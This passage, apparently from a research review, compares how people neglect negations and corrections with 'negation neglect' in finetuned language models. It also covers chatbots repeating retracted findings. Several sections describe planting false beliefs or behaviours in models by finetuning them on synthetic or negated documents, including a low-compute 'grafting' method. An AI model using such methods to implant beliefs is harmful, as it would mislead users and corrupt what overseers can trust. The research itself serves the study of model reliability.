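The differences within groups were not significant. If people tagged only falsehoods, they should have remembered "false" badges better than "true" ones, because a "true" badge would leave no more trace in memory than a missing badge. Nadarevic and Bell report that earlier studies with similar controls for guessing also mostly found that people remembered truth and falsity equally well. Their experiment didn't interrupt participants, though, so it challenges the theory of tags more directly than it does Gilbert's result.

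*Processing of veracity cues* (2025) tested memory for connected accounts of events and found that people more often mistook false-labelled information for true. The paper describes this as partly consistent with Spinoza's view that acceptance comes first. In philosophy, *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* lists several recent defenders of that view. There is fairly good evidence that distracted people lose track of a "false" label, at least for unfamiliar and uninformative claims, but much weaker evidence that they must first have believed the statement.

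### "Not" within the sentence

People can also forget a "not", and this is more likely when the negated word has no ready opposite. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) compared descriptions such as "not guilty", which a reader can store as "innocent", with descriptions such as "not adventurous", which have no ready opposite. To remember "not adventurous", a reader has to keep both the word and the negation, and a reader who loses the negation remembers only "adventurous". According to Hasson and colleagues' summary of the results, people less often misremembered a negated statement as an affirmation when the negation supported a meaningful inference or fitted an existing idea.

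Fillenbaum found in 1966 that the most common memory error for informative negations was to remember the opposite adjective instead, such as "closed" for "not open". This error keeps most of the meaning, whereas forgetting the "not" in "not adventurous" leaves a person with a false belief.

The distinction may help explain why the model trained on denials about Brennan Holloway still sometimes filled a blank with "dentist", because "not a dentist" has no single opposite.

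Researchers have studied how quickly readers use a negation by measuring the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually larger when the word is harder to fit with its context or the reader's knowledge. Fischler and colleagues found in 1983 that "tree" produced a larger response than "bird" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", although "A robin is not a tree" is true. Readers seemed to react to the association between the words before taking the negation into account.

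People rarely have a reason to say that a robin is not a tree. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) compared odd negations like this with natural ones, such as saying that red wine in moderation isn't bad for the health. In the natural sentences, words that made the sentence false produced a larger N400 than words that made it true, just as they did without negation. In the odd sentences, the two responses were similar. So negation doesn't have to delay understanding, and some of the apparent difficulty comes from using sentences that people would rarely write.

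Readers who understand a denial may still think worse of the person it concerns. Wegner and colleagues (1981) showed people headlines that linked a public figure to wrongdoing, asked whether there was a link, or denied one. The question harmed people's impressions of the figure nearly as much as the accusation did. The denial did less harm, but still left a worse impression than a neutral headline. Readers could have failed to process "not", or they could have reasonably inferred that someone suspected a link, since newspapers seldom deny one that nobody suspects. Ratings of the person can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking readers whether the link exists would come closer.

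*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) describes a more recent experiment that did measure belief in the claim itself. It tested about 400 people, some of whom read only a fact-check of a false claim that was new to them. After a delay, those who had read the fact-check with full attention believed the claim less than people who had read nothing about it, and distracted readers believed it about as much as those people did.

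### Repetition and false labels

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Gilbert and colleagues found a version of it in a third study, with 30 students who had learned facts about an invented animal called a glark. The students' accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.5% if they had speed-read a false statement about glarks, without being told it was false, about ten seconds before judging it.

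The main explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that repetition makes them easier to process (fluency), and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. A rival theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement seem more coherent.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They used Hedges' *g*, which here is the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, in standard deviations. The overall effect was 0.37 after they corrected for signs of publication bias. It was 0.43 when participants had no cue about truth at the first reading, which puts the average repeated statement above about two thirds of new ones. When a cue marked the statement as false,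 the effect was −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.33 to −0.03), meaning that participants rated repeated statements as less true than new ones on average.

A negative value means that, after reading claims marked as false, people rated them on average as less true than claims they had never seen. Finetuning models on negated documents had the opposite effect.

The researchers who named negation neglect rely on this meta-analysis for their view that annotations like theirs cancel the illusory truth effect in people. The overall average supports them, but it combines very different cues. In the *Supplementary Information*, Ye and colleagues give separate estimates for each kind, with the number of effects behind each estimate in brackets here:

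| Cue at first reading | Effect when it signals "true" | Effect when it signals "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words such as "It is certain that" or "It is unlikely that" | 0.16 (7) | 0.01 (10) |
| Reliability of the source | 0.64 (16) | −0.21 (16) |
| A "true" or "false" label | −0.60 (1) | 0.27 (5) |
| Feedback after each judgement | 0.67 (2) | −0.58 (2) |
| Feedback after all the statements | 0.75 (7) | −0.90 (7) |

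The "false" label is the cue most like the warnings in negated documents, and it has one of the weakest results. Its confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.57, so the label might have cancelled the repetition effect or done nothing. Wording may explain some of the uncertainty. Ye and colleagues note that, in earlier work, labelling a claim as disputed by a fact-checker had little impact, while labelling it simply "false" eliminated the repetition effect.

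Distance from the statement doesn't seem to weaken a cue. Feedback given after all the statements, sometimes only at the start of the final test, produced the largest reversal. It may work well because people receive it shortly before they have to use it, an advantage that a finetuned model doesn't have.

General warnings did less than cues about particular statements. Telling people before the first reading that some statements might be false had no reliable effect across the studies (0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without). But Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, conclude that warnings at first reading do weaken the gain from repetition. They also found that people rated unknown statements as more credible when the surrounding statements were blatantly true than when they were blatantly false. This held even without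 a warning, and for both new and repeated statements.

Ye and colleagues excluded studies that repeated a statement in contradictory form, so their results don't show how reading "Sheeran did not win" affects a later judgment of "Sheeran won". They discuss Udry and Barber's proposal that repetition increases perceived truth only if both versions have the same meaning. If that is right, a denial in the same sentence as the claim should not make the claim seem truer later, provided the reader still remembers the "not".

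Questions also mention a claim without asserting it. In experiments with 325 and 235 participants, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) first showed people statements phrased as questions, which greatly reduced the illusory truth effect but didn't remove it. So merely mentioning a claim can make it seem slightly more believable, but most of the usual effect depends on reading it as an assertion.

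It is unclear whether people forget a label sooner than the claim. The illusory truth effect persisted in studies with delays of more than a week (0.25), but the meta-analysis had too little data to show whether labels marking claims as false become less effective over that time. If they do, someone could reject the story about Sheeran today and find it familiar and plausible next month. That would resemble negation neglect more closely than any of these average effects do.

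### Same-sentence and separate-sentence denials

No published experiment appears to have compared what people believe when the same claims come with a local denial and when they come with a distant one. Weil, Schul and Mayo, in *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation*, address the related question of whether people need an explicit negation to correct something evidently false.

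The estimates by Ye and colleagues allow a rough, indirect comparison between doubt in the same sentence as a claim and doubt in a separate label. The repetition effect was 0.01 for claims that opened with "It is unlikely that" and 0.27 for claims with separate "false" labels. That seems to favour the same sentence, but with so few effects, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.15 to 0.67. The gap was wider after adjusting for other features of the studies, with the opening words lowering the effect by 0.57 relative to no cue and labels making no difference (0.04). The main text of the meta-analysis reports these differences as effect sizes, so the opening words appear to reverse the effect when they only cancelled it.

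The comparison is also weak because opening words that signalled truth produced a small effect too, 0.16, so readers seem to have responded only slightly to whether the words meant "certain" or "unlikely". The words may have worked mainly by making people think about truth at all. Asking for a truth judgement at first reading does the same, and it also weakens the effect. Separate information about a source's reliability made a much bigger difference, with effects of 0.64 for reliable sources and −0.21 for unreliable ones. People therefore don't show the clear advantage for same-sentence denials that Mayne and colleagues found in models. "It is unlikely that" is also weaker than "did not", and it leaves the claim itself in affirmative wording.

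Researchers could test this directly by showing people unfamiliar claims in four forms: as a plain assertion, with "not" inside the sentence, after "It is false that", and followed by a separate "That is false". Half of the claims should have a ready opposite and half should not, since work by Mayo and colleagues suggests that this affects how well people remember a negation. The researchers would test some people immediately and others after several weeks, with new claims mixed in. To detect a true difference as small as 0.26 standard deviations between two wordings 80% of the time, they would need about 230 people per group, more than ten times as many as Gilbert had for the study with faces.

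## How people respond to corrections that come after a story or report

Readers of a longer text may already have used a false claim to make sense of other events by the time they reach the denial. Psychologists call any later statement that the claim was wrong a correction, even if it doesn't say what happened instead. They have found that people often keep relying on a claim after reading and understanding its correction. This is called the continued influence effect.

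### The warehouse fire

Much of this research uses a story about a stationery warehouse fire from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a version in 13 short messages, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. According to the fifth message, a closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One group read in the next message that this was wrong and that the closet had been empty before the fire. Another group read the same correction in message 12. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty.

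The students then wrote a summary from memory, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered 22 questions. Ten were about facts in the messages, and ten were about conclusions that the messages didn't state, such as what could have caused the explosions. The last two were about whether the students had noticed a correction. A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that fitted a fire involving carelessly stored paint and gas.

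The control group gave an average of 1.3 such answers, students with the late correction gave 3.5, and students with the immediate correction gave 4.0. All of the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction, so few of them had overlooked it.

Putting the denial next to the claim didn't help. With about 21 students per group, the published statistics are consistent with a small benefit: the immediate correction could have prevented about half an answer more per student than the late one. Even that would be a small part of the difference between the corrected students and the control group, which was more than two answers. Placing the denial closer didn't help language models either, even when one directly followed every mention of a claim.

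Students who read the correction in the next message probably used the paint to explain the fire after learning that it wasn't there. They had little time to draw conclusions from the paint before the correction, and they hadn't yet read about the features of the fire that it could explain. This counts against the explanation that readers draw conclusions before a correction arrives, then fail to find and revise them all.

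Half of the corrected students read that there were "no cans of paint or gas cylinders" in the closet, which is close to a local denial. The others read that the closet "reportedly containing" these things had been empty. Students who read the direct wording mentioned the paint and gas slightly less often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Why another cause helps

Readers might return to the paint just because it is easy to remember. Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested this in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* by telling some students that the closet was empty but that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. They found that the paint influenced people when it could explain the fire. Although 80% of the students told about the shop remembered what it sold, they gave an average of only 1.13 answers involving flammable materials, compared with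 3.40 from students who had read about paint in the closet and then its correction.

If readers keep relying on a claim because it fills a gap in the story, a different explanation should make them rely on it less. In another experiment, some of the 81 students learned that the closet had been empty and then that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. Bush, Johnson and Seifert later gave 116 students corrections that explained how the mistake had come about (*The Implications of Corrections*, 1994). The table shows the average number of answers that relied on the paint or gas.

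| Study | What readers learned about the paint and gas | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Seifert | In the closet, never corrected | 4.32 |
| | Closet was empty | 4.14 |
| | Closet was empty, and there were signs of arson | 2.60 |
| | Never mentioned, but there were signs of arson | 2.10 |
| Bush and colleagues | In the closet, never corrected | 4.05 |
| | None ever stored anywhere on the premises | 3.16 |
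| | Closet was empty | 2.16 |
| | Closet held coffee and soda instead | 1.85 |
| | A strike had stopped the delivery | 1.74 |
| | Never mentioned | 0.70 |

Readers given the arson evidence drew conclusions close to those of people who had never heard of the paint. But across all the memory tests, they still referred directly to the paint or gas an average of 3.25 times, compared with 3.71 after the bare denial and 0.29 when the story never mentioned either.

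Bush and colleagues suggest that a bare denial fails partly because it breaks the conventions of conversation. People expect a speaker to say only things that are true and relevant, so when a speaker asserts something and then withdraws it, they wonder why it came up. An explanation resolves this confusion, while a more emphatic denial may add to it. The emphatic denial produced one more answer per student than the simple one, but a difference that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

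The evidence that explaining the mistake helps is weaker than the researchers' main comparison suggests. They compared the two explained corrections with the two bare denials combined, and most of the difference came from the poor result for the emphatic denial. Students who read the simple denial did only 0.3 to 0.4 answers worse than those who read the explained corrections, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 19.

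The results of these experiments also differ on how well a simple denial works. It hardly helped in 1993 but removed more than half of the paint's influence in 1994. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the fire study online and also got mixed results. In their smaller experiments, a simple denial reduced reliance when people typed their answers, but not reliably when they divided points between possible answers. In the larger experiments, it reduced reliance when people divided points, but not reliably when they typed. Supplying the arson explanation reduced reliance with both types of question.

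### The size of the effect

The main experiment in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) found a very large gap between corrected readers and readers who had never heard of the paint. *I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) estimated that gap at 1.52 standard deviations, repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers, and confirmed the effect.

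Across the wider literature, misinformation keeps much less of its influence after a correction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05 (p = 0.045), equivalent to roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect varied a good deal. Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time passed before the correction. They worked better when they were coherent and came from the same source as the false claim.

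Larger recent experiments also find that corrections considerably lower people's reliance on false claims. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (2024), 292 people rated their agreement with conclusions based on false claims. Correcting the claims and discrediting their source both lowered agreement. The correction accounted for about 35% of the otherwise unexplained variation in scores, and discrediting the source accounted for about 23%. The continued influence effect doesn't always appear. In the three experiments in *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), people read 27 statements about a man called John, sometimes including a damaging one that the researchers later retracted. The evidence was mixed on whether the retracted statement still affected people's impressions of him.

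Researchers disagree about how well corrections of scientific claims work. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín (2023) found an average benefit of only 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend it in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, explaining that they combined several kinds of research, including studies of debunking and of continued influence. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, found that the result depends on the method of analysis.

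The measured effect of a correction depends on the comparison group. After a perfect correction, people would believe a claim much less than people who saw it uncorrected, and as much as people who never saw it. The first comparison would show a large effect and the second would show none, so averaging them could make a successful correction look weak.

### Before, during or after the claim

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, directly tested the effect of a denial's position. Across two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false news headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it and some just after it, while a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

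Tags shown afterwards reduced mistakes by 25.3% compared with no tags, and tags shown alongside reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand, which most resemble the warning "the following story is false", were the least useful. They increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other.

The advantage of waiting came largely from true headlines. For false ones, a tag afterwards lowered the average rating by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and a tag alongside lowered it by 0.08, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. A tag beforehand had no detectable effect. These changes are small, but a one-word tag seen a week before the test is a much weaker intervention than a detailed correction given just before it.

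Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag after the headline works as feedback. The reader has already judged the headline, so the answer is more memorable, especially if it is a surprise. Someone who knows beforehand that a headline is false has no judgement to revise and may give it less attention. The advantage of tagging afterwards might shrink for people who scroll past headlines without judging them.

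Other studies also favour corrections that come afterwards. *How to Unring the Bell*, a meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, found that rebuttals worked better than forewarnings. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) found that debunking a false AI-generated text reduced people's reliance on it, but warning them beforehand did not reliably do so. Warnings can help if they are specific. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on retracted information if they had first read a detailed account of the continued influence effect.

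Within a correction, the order of the false claim and the fact seems to matter less. Fact-checkers traditionally state the myth, label it false and then explain why. This order may help readers notice the conflict, because the myth is fresh in their minds when they reach the correction, and it means they read the correction last. But stating the myth first also makes it more familiar, so some public health advice recommends starting with the fact. Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared these orders in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021) and concluded that the choice had a limited effect.

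These experiments give little support to the idea that a denial works better when it is closer to the claim. The warehouse readers did not detectably benefit from a correction on the next page, and a tag on the same screen as a headline worked no better than one on the following screen. Long delays may still do harm, as Walter and Tukachinsky found, because people have more time to forget or to build on the claim.

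### Warnings that people remember as endorsements

If people remember a claim longer than its label, repeating a warning could make the claim more believable. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues tested this in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005) with 32 people aged 71 to 86 and 32 aged 18 to 25. They showed participants health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared once and others three times, always with the label. Half an hour or three days later, participants said whether each claim was true, false or new.

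| Participants and delay | False claims called true after one warning | After three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Older, half an hour | 28% | 17% |
| Older, three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger, three days | 24% | 14% |

Repeating a warning that a claim was false helped older adults at first, so they must have taken in the warning. Three days later, they were more likely to think a false claim was true if they had been warned about it three times rather than once. Skurnik and colleagues argue that they had forgotten the warning but still found the claim familiar, and people tend to treat familiar claims as true. This result is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's theory that people first accept a statement and then tag it as false, because three chances to attach a tag should work at least as well as one.

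The backfire result comes from few people and few claims. Each participant saw nine false claims once and nine three times, so the rise from 28% to 40% is about one extra mistake per person, in a group of around 16. A second experiment found a related effect after only 20 minutes. Older adults saw some claims twice without a label and learned that they were false only on the third showing. They called these claims true 35% of the time, compared with 24% for claims they had seen once. Because people received only one warning, this experiment mainly shows that familiar claims are harder to discredit.

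Later research has generally not found that corrections backfire. Brashier and colleagues cite Wood and Porter (2019) for the finding that corrections rarely strengthen a false belief, and other studies for the view that a correction should restate the myth. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024) tested younger and older adults on details of headlines they had seen corrected. Older adults were no more likely to choose the fake details, and repeating the fake headline before correcting it made no overall difference. The researchers think repetition may have helped some memories and harmed others. The study is evidence against a general rule that familiarity makes corrections strengthen false beliefs, although it varied how often people saw the headline, while Skurnik's experiment varied how often they saw the warning. The fact-check experiment described earlier also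 found no backfire, even among distracted readers.

### Errors learned from fiction

Readers of a novel know that its events are invented, but they still pick up facts from it. In a typical experiment, people read short stories that contain some false statements about the real world, such as a character's remark that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. They then take a general knowledge quiz and repeat some of the errors in their answers.

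Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried three ways of preventing this. Warning students that the stories contained errors made no difference. Combining the warning with simpler stories, written for 11- and 12-year-olds, didn't help either, though these should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes. Having students check for errors after every sentence did help, but 5% of the errors they identified still appeared in their quiz answers, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the study.

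Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* that readers became more likely to repeat errors when the researchers drew attention to them in the text. Attention seems to help people remember a detail without necessarily leading them to check it.

A general warning about fiction resembles a distant denial that doesn't make clear which claims it covers. Novels contain many true details about cities and history, so trusting a novel's geography isn't absurd. These experiments don't suggest that people come to believe the plot. Believing that Sheeran won a medal is like finishing a novel convinced that its hero exists, which is a much stranger mistake than misremembering a capital.

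### Failure to update or failure to remember

Psychologists have two main explanations for continued influence. People may fail to work the correction into their understanding of events, or they may fail to retrieve it when they need it. A 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, presents both.

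The arson result supports the idea of failed updating. A reader builds a causal account of the fire, and removing the paint leaves the fumes and explosions unexplained. Petrol-soaked rags provide another explanation for them. Corrections that supply a replacement may have a similar advantage in models, where adding the real winner to the denials reduced average belief to 39.9%.

But people can show the same pattern even if they never built an account around the claim. In Connor Desai and Reimers's two larger experiments, with 323 people, some readers first heard of the paint in the correction, which stated that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. They still relied on the paint about as much as people who had read the original report and then the correction. They had no earlier belief to give up, so they may have recalled the paint without recalling that the message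 denied it.

Laurent and colleagues object that the two groups could also have matched because the correction removed all the influence of the original report. The multiple-choice answers fit this explanation better than the typed answers do. When people chose between possible answers, both groups relied on the paint less than readers who never saw a correction. When people typed their own answers, all three groups mentioned the paint about equally often. These typed answers look similar to the finetuned model's "dentist" errors.

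The tag experiment favours failed retrieval, because tags worked better after the headline than before it. If the main difficulty were revising a belief, a tag before the headline should work best, since the reader would never form the belief. Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and its correction but lose the correction sooner. *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* (2022) reports that false details crept into people's memories less often when they remembered that a headline had been corrected. That link could arise because some people have better memories overall, but *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) provides experimental support for failed retrieval, since simple reminders about accuracy made the effects of corrections last longer.

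People can remember a correction and still fail to recall it when they need it. A question about toxic fumes brings paint to mind automatically, but recalling that the closet was empty takes effort. This would explain how over 90% of the warehouse readers could report the correction and still use the paint in their answers. Seeing the claim and its correction together may help by linking them in memory, so that remembering one brings back the other.

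### How people compare with models

We can compare the warehouse and training experiments on a common scale by calculating the share of a claim's effect that each denial removed.

| Readers or models | Type of denial | Share of effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| People, Johnson and Seifert | Bare denial | 8% |
| | Denial with another cause | 77% |
| People, Bush and colleagues | Simple denial | 56% |
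| | Emphatic denial | 27% |
| | Denial with an explanation | 66–69% |
| Models, Mayne and colleagues | Distant denials | 4% |
| | Distant denials with corrections | 58% |

Although the worst human result looks almost as bad as negation neglect on this scale, the warehouse scores count any use of the paint in answers to questions that invite speculation, including hedged answers such as "if there was paint". (The 8% uses the arson group as its baseline because that experiment had no group that heard of neither paint nor arson.) When Johnson and Seifert asked 61 students directly what was responsible for the fire, only eight blamed the flammable materials, even though some had never read a correction. By contrast, a finetuned model asserts the false claim when asked directly.

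The difference between people and models is clearer in how much belief remains after a correction. Suppose degrees of belief follow a normal distribution and 2.5% of people accept a claim before reading about it, the same rate as the models before finetuning. A remaining influence of 0.1 standard deviations, the average across studies, would raise that figure to about 3%. Even the 1.52 standard deviations from the original warehouse experiment would raise it only to about 33%, compared with 88.6% for the models after finetuning.

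The test conditions favour people, though. Most of them answered within an hour of reading the denial, so their task was closer to that of a model with the documents in its prompt, which had a belief rate of 15.3%. They had also seen the claim far less often than the finetuned models had. In a closer comparison, people would read dozens of consistent articles over several weeks, each labelled false, and be tested a month later.

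## Evidence from retracted papers, fiction and deployed chatbots

Almost all the evidence on models so far comes from text that researchers wrote for an experiment. A retracted scientific paper is the closest thing to a negated document in ordinary training data. A journal that withdraws a paper usually puts a notice at the top and leaves the text below unchanged, so the text still presents the findings as true.

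Mayne described some rough early checks of retracted papers in the discussion under the post. In some cases, a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about the subject, but identified the study as retracted when asked about it directly. This could be negation neglect in practice, with the model learning both the finding and the retraction notice but failing to connect them. Mayne gave no figures, and the team didn't pursue the idea because the result had too many other possible explanations.

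The training data may include copies of the paper from before its retraction. Other texts repeat its finding or report that the journal withdrew it. Later training may also have taught the model to be careful about topics such as vaccines.

A retraction is also weaker than a denial, because it doesn't necessarily mean that a paper's findings are false. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) matched retraction records against peS2o, an open collection of academic papers for training language models. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for only 27% of the matched papers, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarised finding can be true, so a model that repeats it may not be wrong.

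### Models answering from memory

The most direct published test is in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 61 claims from high-profile retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true, apparently without web search. About 66% of the answers supported the claim at least in part, 22% called it unproven or unsupported, and 1% called it false. The model endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

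The study has no comparison group, so the 66% is hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini might agree with two thirds of all plausible scientific statements, including ones that were not in its training data. Asking it about similar claims from valid papers, and about invented claims, would show how much the retracted papers contributed to the 66%.

The model consistently doubted five of the claims, three of them about COVID-19. Many articles plainly state that ivermectin doesn't treat COVID-19, for example, and a model can learn this from them without relying on any retraction notice. OpenAI may also have trained the model to be cautious about public health.

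Thelwall and colleagues also asked the model to rate the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the papers averaged between 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. They also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and these notices scored 1.01 and 1.13. The model therefore seemed to respond to a notice in the prompt but not to one it might have read in training, although those two prompts contained no research to rate and would probably have scored badly anyway.

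A model can only neglect a retraction notice if it has learned something from it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of about 48,800 answers about valid papers.

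All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. They had evidently learned something about these papers, probably from overlapping training data. But all three missed the same 125 of the 161 retractions. The models may never have learned the retraction label for most of these papers, or may have learned it but been unable to recall it from a title and abstract. In the negation neglect experiments, by contrast, every document carried a label, and there were thousands of documents per claim.

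The prompt may also have kept the models from using some of what they had learned in training. They often answered that the supplied text gave no sign of a retraction, as if they had only searched the abstract. They did much better when the text labeled the paper as retracted. The set of valid papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" in the title, and given the full text, the models identified these as retracted in eight of nine answers.

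To find out whether models neglect retractions they can identify, researchers would have to ask the same model whether each paper was retracted and whether its finding is true. If the model endorsed the findings of retracted papers as often when it identified the retraction as when it didn't, that would support negation neglect. The two studies by Thelwall used many of the same papers but different models, so their results can't be combined in this way. A new study would also need far more papers, since each model identified at most 29 retractions.

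### Chatbots that can search the web

A chatbot with web search can find a retraction notice and read it in context, and models handle labels much better in context than in training data. If the chatbot still misses the retraction, the search may have failed, so the error is weak evidence about training.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers. Five of these were the most recent retractions as of May 2025, probably too late for most of the models to have learned about them in training. Each tool had five tasks for each paper, from giving an overview of the topic to explaining why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five right for eight papers. Three tools designed for research got all five right for none of the papers. The marking was strict, and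 calling a paper "controversial" counted as an error. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tools had failed at retrieval or at reasoning.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers. This was not a mistake in itself, because each question asked which study had reached a particular conclusion, and the right answer was a retracted paper. ChatGPT mentioned the retraction in about half of the 93 answers, and Grok 3 did so in about a third. DeepSeek-V3 never did, but it invented references in 82 answers, so it seldom had a retraction to report.

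Chatbots may also connect retractions with an author more than with particular papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, who has an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other researchers called J. Boldt. Suspicion of Boldt's work is reasonable, but it doesn't help a reader work out which findings to reject.

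Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, ran a similar test on news. It asked chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing fact checks of them. Several chatbots gave misinformation both times. Grok and one Gemini model used the new fact checks to correct themselves, and one chatbot cited links, so at least some of them were searching the web, but it isn't clear whether the others were.

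A chatbot's answers soon after an article is published are not good evidence about negation neglect, because developers seldom have time to train a model on the article so quickly. If the chatbot corrects itself using the article, it has almost certainly retrieved it through search. If it repeats the error, it has probably not searched, or has relied on the wrong pages.

Web search can introduce falsehoods as well as correct them. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, chatbots' rate of false claims rose from 18% to 35% in a year. During that year, developers gave the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions, so either change could have caused the rise. Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), mostly debunking false stories spread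 by China, Iran and Russia when asked 30 questions about them.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that tested models with and without a source, which separates what they learned in training from what they can do with evidence in the prompt. Models relying on their own knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each possible verdict equal weight and has a maximum of 1. With summaries from the fact-checking site PolitiFact in the prompt, the best score was 0.90. The gap resembles the one between finetuning and reading in context, but a summary of a fact check can come close to stating the verdict.

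### Why models know that Harry Potter is fictional

Models could have learned that Harry Potter is fictional from plain descriptions of the books and films, so the objection that they know this is weak evidence about labels in pretraining. A better test would be a novel that makes a false claim about a real person, appears in the training data often enough for a model to memorise it, and has attracted almost no discussion. A commenter asked whether anyone knew of such a case, and Mayne suggested retracted papers as an alternative.

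Models can also recognise fiction from its content, as the model trained on unlabelled documents about a San Francisco earthquake sometimes did. But labelling documents as fictional didn't stop finetuned models from asserting the claims in them.

Finetuning can also damage what a model already knows about fiction. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, finetuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about AI systems with unusual behaviours, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. They measured how likely the model was to call various people and things "real" rather than "fictional". The probability rose from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter, although the documents had nothing to do with him, and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*.

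This may partly be a change in how the model answers. In probes of the model's activations, made-up things looked only slightly more real than before (50%, up from 45%), while real things looked less real (60%, down from 76%). Starting each document with a masked marker, as Slocum and colleagues did, also removed much of the effect.

The drift was much smaller when the synthetic documents came earlier in training. Nutter and colleagues trained a version of Qwen on them before the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Its tendency to call unrelated made-up things real was then 5 percentage points higher than a control model's, whereas finetuning the finished assistant raised it by roughly 30 points. This partly supports the objection about Harry Potter, because finetuning a finished model can blur fact and fiction more than earlier training does. However, this result concerns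 unrelated entities, not claims that the documents label as false.

The researchers also developed grafting, an approximation that takes less compute. They train a LoRA add-on on the pretrained model, then attach it to the finished assistant. With five of the false claims from *Negation Neglect*, grafting produced a belief score of 82%, compared with 93% for ordinary finetuning, so a model can adopt false claims when it learns them from its pretrained state. Comparing grafts trained on positive and negated documents would test, with little compute, whether labels matter more at that stage. It couldn't show whether assistant training teaches a model to respect labels it has already read, because grafting reuses assistant training that was done without the documents.

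### Testing labels in an open training corpus

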